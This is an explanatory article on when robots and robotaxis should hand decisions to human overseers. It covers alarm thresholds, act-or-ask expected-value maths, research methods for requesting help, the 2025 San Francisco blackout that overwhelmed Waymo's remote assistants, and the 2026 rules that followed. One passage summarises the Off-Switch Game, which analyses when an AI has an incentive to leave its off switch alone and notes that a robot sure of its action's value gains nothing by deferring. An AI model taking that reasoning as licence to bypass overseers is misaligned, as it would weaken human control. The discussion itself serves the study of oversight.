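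An adaptive threshold can follow slow changes without a new calibration set. For a 10% target, the system could raise the threshold by nine small steps after each false alarm and lower it by one after each successful run without an alarm. As long as the threshold stays within fixed bounds, the rises and falls must nearly cancel over time, which brings the false-alarm rate on successful runs to one in ten. This rule requires knowing whether each interrupted run would have succeeded. It controls only the long-run average, so the rate can be much higher just after a sudden change. If a dirty lens raises the scores of successful runs but not those of failures, the threshold also rises and the alarm misses more failures.

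## Handing the decision to a person

An alarm helps only if it leads to a better action than the one the controller would have chosen. Many designs respond to an alarm by asking a person what to do, which is a form of deferral. Whether this makes the machine safer depends on how often the person is right, how long they take to answer and what happens while the machine waits.

### When asking beats acting

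Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 if it turns out well and −10 if it turns out badly. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the chance of a good result is 0.6, acting at once is worth

$$0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2.$$

Now suppose the robot first asks an overseer, who can veto the action. A perfect overseer allows every good action and vetoes every bad one, so asking has an expected value of $0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6$.

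Real overseers make mistakes. If the overseer gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, asking is worth

$$6(1-e)-4e=6-10e.$$

The value of asking the overseer falls to 2, the same as acting alone, when the overseer errs 40% of the time, which is also how often the robot's proposals are wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot would otherwise act, asking helps only if the overseer errs less often than the robot.

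In general, let the action gain $G$ with probability $p$ and lose $L$ otherwise, and let $c$ be the cost of asking. Asking beats acting when

$$(1-p)\,L\,(1-e)>p\,G\,e+c.$$

The left side is the harm that the overseer prevents, and the right side is the benefit lost to mistaken vetoes plus the losses from delay and from using the overseer's attention. In the example, asking an overseer who errs 10% of the time is worth 5, an advantage of 3. If using the overseer's attention reduces that value by 1 and each second of waiting reduces it by 0.02, the advantage is gone after 100 seconds.

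The stakes can matter more than the robot's confidence. If an action gains 10 with probability 99% and loses 1,000 otherwise, acting has an expected value of −0.1, while asking an overseer who errs 10% of the time has an expected value of 7.9, before subtracting the time and effort of asking. A car that is equally likely to pass an obstacle on either side has one bit of action entropy, but if both sides are clear, an overseer has no reason to veto either choice and asking only adds delay. The calculation needs the probability that an action will turn out well, which is different from the probability that the policy will choose it.

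The underlying argument comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. Their robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Let $U$ be the action's value to the person, which the robot doesn't know. A rational person who knows $U$ allows the action only if $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. Since $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ and never less than 0,

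$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\ge\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

The robot therefore never does worse by waiting, and it does better if $U$ could be either positive or negative. The game was meant to show why a machine uncertain about human preferences has a reason to leave its off switch alone. If the robot is already sure of the sign of $U$, it gains nothing by waiting, and if the person makes mistakes, waiting can leave it worse off.

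The result depends on the assumptions that waiting does no harm and that the person knows more than the robot. A remote operator may see the same misleading camera image that the car uses, and is then most likely to be wrong when the car is wrong. An operator who approves every request adds nothing. In the example, asking is then worth $6-4=2$ minus any loss from the delay, while acting without asking is worth 2.

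Robotaxi companies reply that the car also checks the person's advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven US companies it covered gave this assurance. Having both checks is much safer than having one only if they rarely fail together. The report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo robotaxi that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote operator had given the car incorrect information.

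### Asking, acting or learning

A robot also has to ask for the right kind of help. If someone tells it to "move the cup to a bin" and there are two bins, a person can briefly say which one to use. If the robot can't grasp the cup, a verbal answer won't help. The detector INSIGHT predicts whether a robot needs help, but not which kind.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, separate the two cases with a method called Uncertainty-aware Policy Steering (UPS).

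1. The robot's policy proposes ten plans.
2. A learned simulator predicts what the robot's cameras would see under each plan.
3. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, such as "Robot inserts the block into the back right hole."
4. The model assigns a probability to each distinct outcome being what the user wants, and to "none of the above".
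5. A conformal threshold, set on 80 labelled examples, determines which options stay on the list.

If one plan remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user a question and repeats the check with the answer. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to steer the arm by hand and later uses those movements to train a small correction to its policy.

The fourth step is prone to overconfidence. Suppose a user wants the block in "my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten plans go to the right. If asked directly, the language model tends to pick the right-hand hole. UPS instead has the model list what the user might mean, assign each meaning a probability, and judge the outcomes under each one separately. Because the user might be left-handed, "none of the above" then gets some probability.

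The tests covered one simulated task (placing a nut on a peg) and two tasks on a real arm. Each entry in the table is a success rate over 20 trials, so a single trial changes it by five percentage points. The "uncalibrated" column is an earlier method in which a language model picks a plan without a conformal threshold and never asks a person.

| Task and instruction | Policy alone | Uncalibrated | UPS with questions | UPS after retraining |
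|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut, clear | 45% | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| Nut, ambiguous | 25% | 25% | 55% | 65% |
| Cup, clear | 35% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Cup, ambiguous | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Block, clear | 30% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| Block, ambiguous | 30% | 40% | 55% | 70% |

Asking questions helped most when the instruction was ambiguous. On clear instructions, the results differed by one trial in either direction. The threshold was set to keep every correct option on the list in 85% of cases. This does not mean an 85% success rate, because a correct request for help still leaves the task undone. The 85% guarantee also depends on the sentences describing the outcomes accurately.

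UPS needed less physical help than two older methods. On the cup task, people controlled the arm for 6% of the steps with UPS, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot requested help because several networks disagreed. On the block task, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. Yuan and colleagues count a question as one step, which favours a method that asks questions, but the figures also leave out the effort of watching the robot continuously, which is required only when a person steps in at will.

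### Requests based on the spread of actions

*Uncertainty Comes for Free* (He, Cao and Ciocarlie, 2025) takes its signal from the policy itself, whereas UPS needs a simulator and a language model. A diffusion policy starts with a random movement and removes noise from it in steps, using a network that predicts what to remove. The method samples positions around the robot's hand and runs this network on each. The results form a field of arrows pointing towards where the policy would move the hand.

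The method then sorts the arrows into groups by fitting several bell curves, and computes

$$\text{uncertainty}=D+\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}.$$

$D$ is the average of one minus the cosine of the angle between the groups' mean directions. It is 0 if they all point the same way, 1 for two groups at right angles and 2 for two opposite groups. $\mathrm{Var}$ is the spread within the groups, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, an operator steers the robot until the uncertainty falls again. He et al. report better task performance with fewer interventions than other learned methods of requesting help, in simulation and on real robots. Training on the operators' movements also improved the policy with less data than training on extra full demonstrations did.

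The term $D$ is high wherever demonstrators chose different routes, even at a fork where either route is safe. Asking the operator to decide there wastes effort, particularly if the operator has to take over the controls when a one-word answer would be enough.

REALM, which Hagenow and Shah (2025), in *REALM*, describe, reduces this waste by choosing the kind of help. The robot samples many plans and estimates how much entropy would remain after each of four options: no help, a choice from a short list, a correction along a few directions of movement, or full remote control. For a list of two, it sorts the plans into two clusters and averages the entropy within them. For remote control, it assumes that only the small error of a human hand remains. The score of an option $m$ is

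$$V(m)=\lambda_m\,\frac{h_{\max}-h(m)}{h_{\max}-h_{\min}},$$

where $h(m)$ is the remaining entropy averaged over the plan, $h_{\max}$ is the entropy of a uniform spread over the whole range, and $h_{\min}$ is that of the human hand. The factor $\lambda_m$ is smaller for options that demand more effort.

For example, suppose a gripper can move anywhere along a 2-metre line, and human control is accurate to a 5-centimetre band. Let $\lambda$ be 1 for no help, 0.95 for a choice of two and 0.7 for remote control. With even spreads, the scores are:

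| Where the plans lead | No help | Choice of two | Remote control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One band of 5 cm | 1.00 | at most 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Two separate bands of 5 cm | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Anywhere on the line | 0 | 0.18 | 0.70 |

The robot acts alone in the first case, offers a choice in the second and hands over control in the third. In the second case, an alarm based on entropy alone could not determine whether the robot should offer a choice or request an operator.

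Hagenow and Shah assume that variation in the plans usually matters and that the person knows the right answer. They acknowledge that some variation is harmless, but argue that a method that minimizes human input at least keeps the effort of answering an unnecessary request low. Their user study indicates that people could complete tasks with little input. But the score doesn't estimate harm, so a robot whose plans fall in one narrow band gets a score of 1 for "no help" and continues without asking, even if those plans are wrong.

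### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

These experiments had one robot and a person ready to answer. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, has thousands of cars and a small pool of remote assistants who advise the cars on request but do not steer them. A power cut in San Francisco tested that arrangement in December 2025.

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to roughly 30% of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but in some cases the car requests a remote "confirmation check" before it proceeds. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the outage, the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo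 had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

The city's figures, published over the following months, describe the same event from the street. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a state hearing, counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026 gives "over 1500" stalled robotaxis. If the correct count is of stops rather than cars, some cars may have stopped several times, and there were fewer cars than stops.

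People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's first responders moved at least two of the cars. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. Waymo paused its service, told cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

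In January, Waymo told state regulators that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. But at the March hearing, company representative Sam Cooper said "we did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called what happened an "operational management failure". Each car's request may have been reasonable by itself, because the cars were designed to send one when uncertain, as they were at dark junctions. The trouble came from so many cars sending requests at the same time.

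### Why a whole fleet asks at once

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, 20 operators each take one minute to answer a request. Normally, a car drives for two hours between requests. The fleet then sends about eight requests a minute and the operators can answer 20, so almost every car gets an answer within a minute or so.

Now the lights go out, and each car needs help after ten minutes of driving. The fleet starts sending 100 requests a minute. Cars that are waiting don't send new requests, so the queue doesn't grow for ever, but it levels off at a bad place. If a car drives for $T$ minutes and then waits $R$ minutes for its answer, a full cycle takes $T+R$ minutes, and 1,000 cars send $1{,}000/(T+R)$ requests a minute. With all 20 operators busy, this has to equal 20, so

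$$R=50-T.$$

At $T=10$, each car waits 40 minutes for every ten it drives.

| Driving time between requests | Time until the answer | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | about 1 minute | 8 |
| 1 hour | about 1 minute | 17 |
| 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 400 |
| 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 800 |

If each car requests help once an hour instead of once every two hours, the number of stopped cars barely changes. At one request every half hour, 40% of the fleet stops. About 500 cars are already standing still after the first ten minutes. To keep up at that rate, the company would need about 91 operators, or some way to answer each request in about 12 seconds.

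Planners can miss this danger if they treat the cars as independent. In normal traffic, an average of eight cars need help at any moment. If the cars were independent, the standard deviation would be about three, and 20 operators would seem more than enough. But the cars run the same software with the same threshold, so a single power cut can leave hundreds of them needing help at once. A conformal threshold doesn't prevent this, because it limits each car's average rate of false alarms, not the number of cars that raise one in the same minute.

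Overload can also make itself worse. The legal scholar Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one car might first require moving another. He suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could compound the delays beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. In the example, if these blockages double the time per answer to two minutes, the wait rises from 40 minutes to 90, and 900 of the 1,000 cars stand still.

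Only some of Waymo's figures are public. In a letter of 17 February 2026, published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, the company reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before the answer arrives. If an answer took ten seconds, 70 assistants could handle 420 requests a minute, enough for every car to ask about once every seven minutes. Capacity may be lower in practice because Waymo matches each request to an assistant certified for that type, so the pool for any one type may be much smaller, and because answers probably take longer in a gridlocked city.

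Two weeks after that letter, Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city's supervisors the ratio of operators to cars. All seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can calculate how close a fleet is to overload.

The act-or-ask rule needs queue length as an input. At 0.02 per second, the delay penalty is 1.2 for a one-minute wait and 48 for a 40-minute wait, compared with a benefit of 3 from asking. A car whose threshold assumes a quick answer will keep asking even when the penalty exceeds the benefit, and each request delays the cars behind it in the queue. Raising the threshold when the queue is long would shorten the queue but lead to more mistakes. When hundreds of requests have the same cause, a better remedy is to share one answer among all the cars affected. For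 example, once a person confirms that a district has no power, the system can send every car there that explanation for the dark signals.

### Stopping to wait

In the off-switch game, a robot that is switched off does no harm, but a car that stops in a traffic lane can hold up an ambulance or get hit from behind. If a veto leaves the car blocking traffic, an outcome valued at $-5$, a perfect overseer in the first example is worth $0.6\times10-0.4\times5=4$ instead of 6, before counting the wait.

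Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a car should reach when it can't continue. Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard. In the industry's scale of automation, a level 4 car handles its own fallback, while a level 3 car relies on a person to take over. Smith says a car that merely pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3. Pausing also depends on a working connection, because the car will get no answer if a power cut takes down the wireless network.

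Moving out of the way carries risks too. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Neither stopping nor pulling over is always safe, so a fallback needs as much testing as ordinary driving.

A person may also need time to take control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers in a simulator took to resume control when there was no emergency. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 57 metres in the shorter time and 771 in the longer. An average doesn't show how long the slowest drivers need. They need a warning almost half a minute ahead, so one given as a skid begins would come too late for them.

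Remote operators face a network delay as well. Waymo reported one-way delays of about 150 milliseconds for its assistants in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, who make up about half of them. Senator Markey's office points to research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. For advice, the person's thinking time matters more than the network delay. At 50 km/h, a car moves 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds and about 70 metres in the five seconds someone might spend looking at the scene. Waymo therefore leaves collision avoidance to the car and uses people for less urgent questions, such as how to get around an obstacle.

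Some companies let a person move a stuck car. Tesla's operators can drive one at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped car to move off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 it had never used the tool outside training.

### What Waymo and regulators changed in 2026

Waymo's main technical change was to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". If the information is accurate, this removes a cause of uncertainty and so reduces requests, which is safer than telling the cars to be bolder. The company also told the March hearing that it had set up a triage system for urgent problems, trained its hotline staff further and arranged a permanently open line for large events. It would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

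California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. When emergency officials close off an area electronically, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Remote assistants need training, certification and a driving licence, which can be foreign. The DMV can now also restrict a company's fleet size, roads or hours, where previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

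These rules cover the hotline better than the queue of requests from the cars. The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency officials, but not to those requests. Companies also have to report cars immobilized in a traffic lane, but the definition covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away. A car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes, gets its answer and drives on would seem not to count. On that reading, companies would have to report the 63 retrievals in December but not most of the 1,593 stops.

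In June, Texas also announced rules that require licences and emergency response plans and strengthen oversight of robotaxi fleets, after cars there had blocked first responders (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). On 8 July, the head of the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to all developers about a pattern of driverless cars entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identifies Waymo as the letter's real target. NHTSA demanded that companies fix the problem immediately and present their solutions by the end of the month (*Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*). The agency is also drafting its first major guidance for developers since 2017, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists remote assistance among the subjects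 open for comment.

According to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026), California added fines in October for companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. The 40-minute ambulance delay would have exceeded that limit.

On 17 November 2026, the California DMV took the strongest measure so far and barred Waymo from the state's freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). According to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, such a finding can also justify revoking a permit under the April rules, so the ban is the milder option. Waymo then paused freeway driving throughout the United States. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of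 its self-driving cars*).
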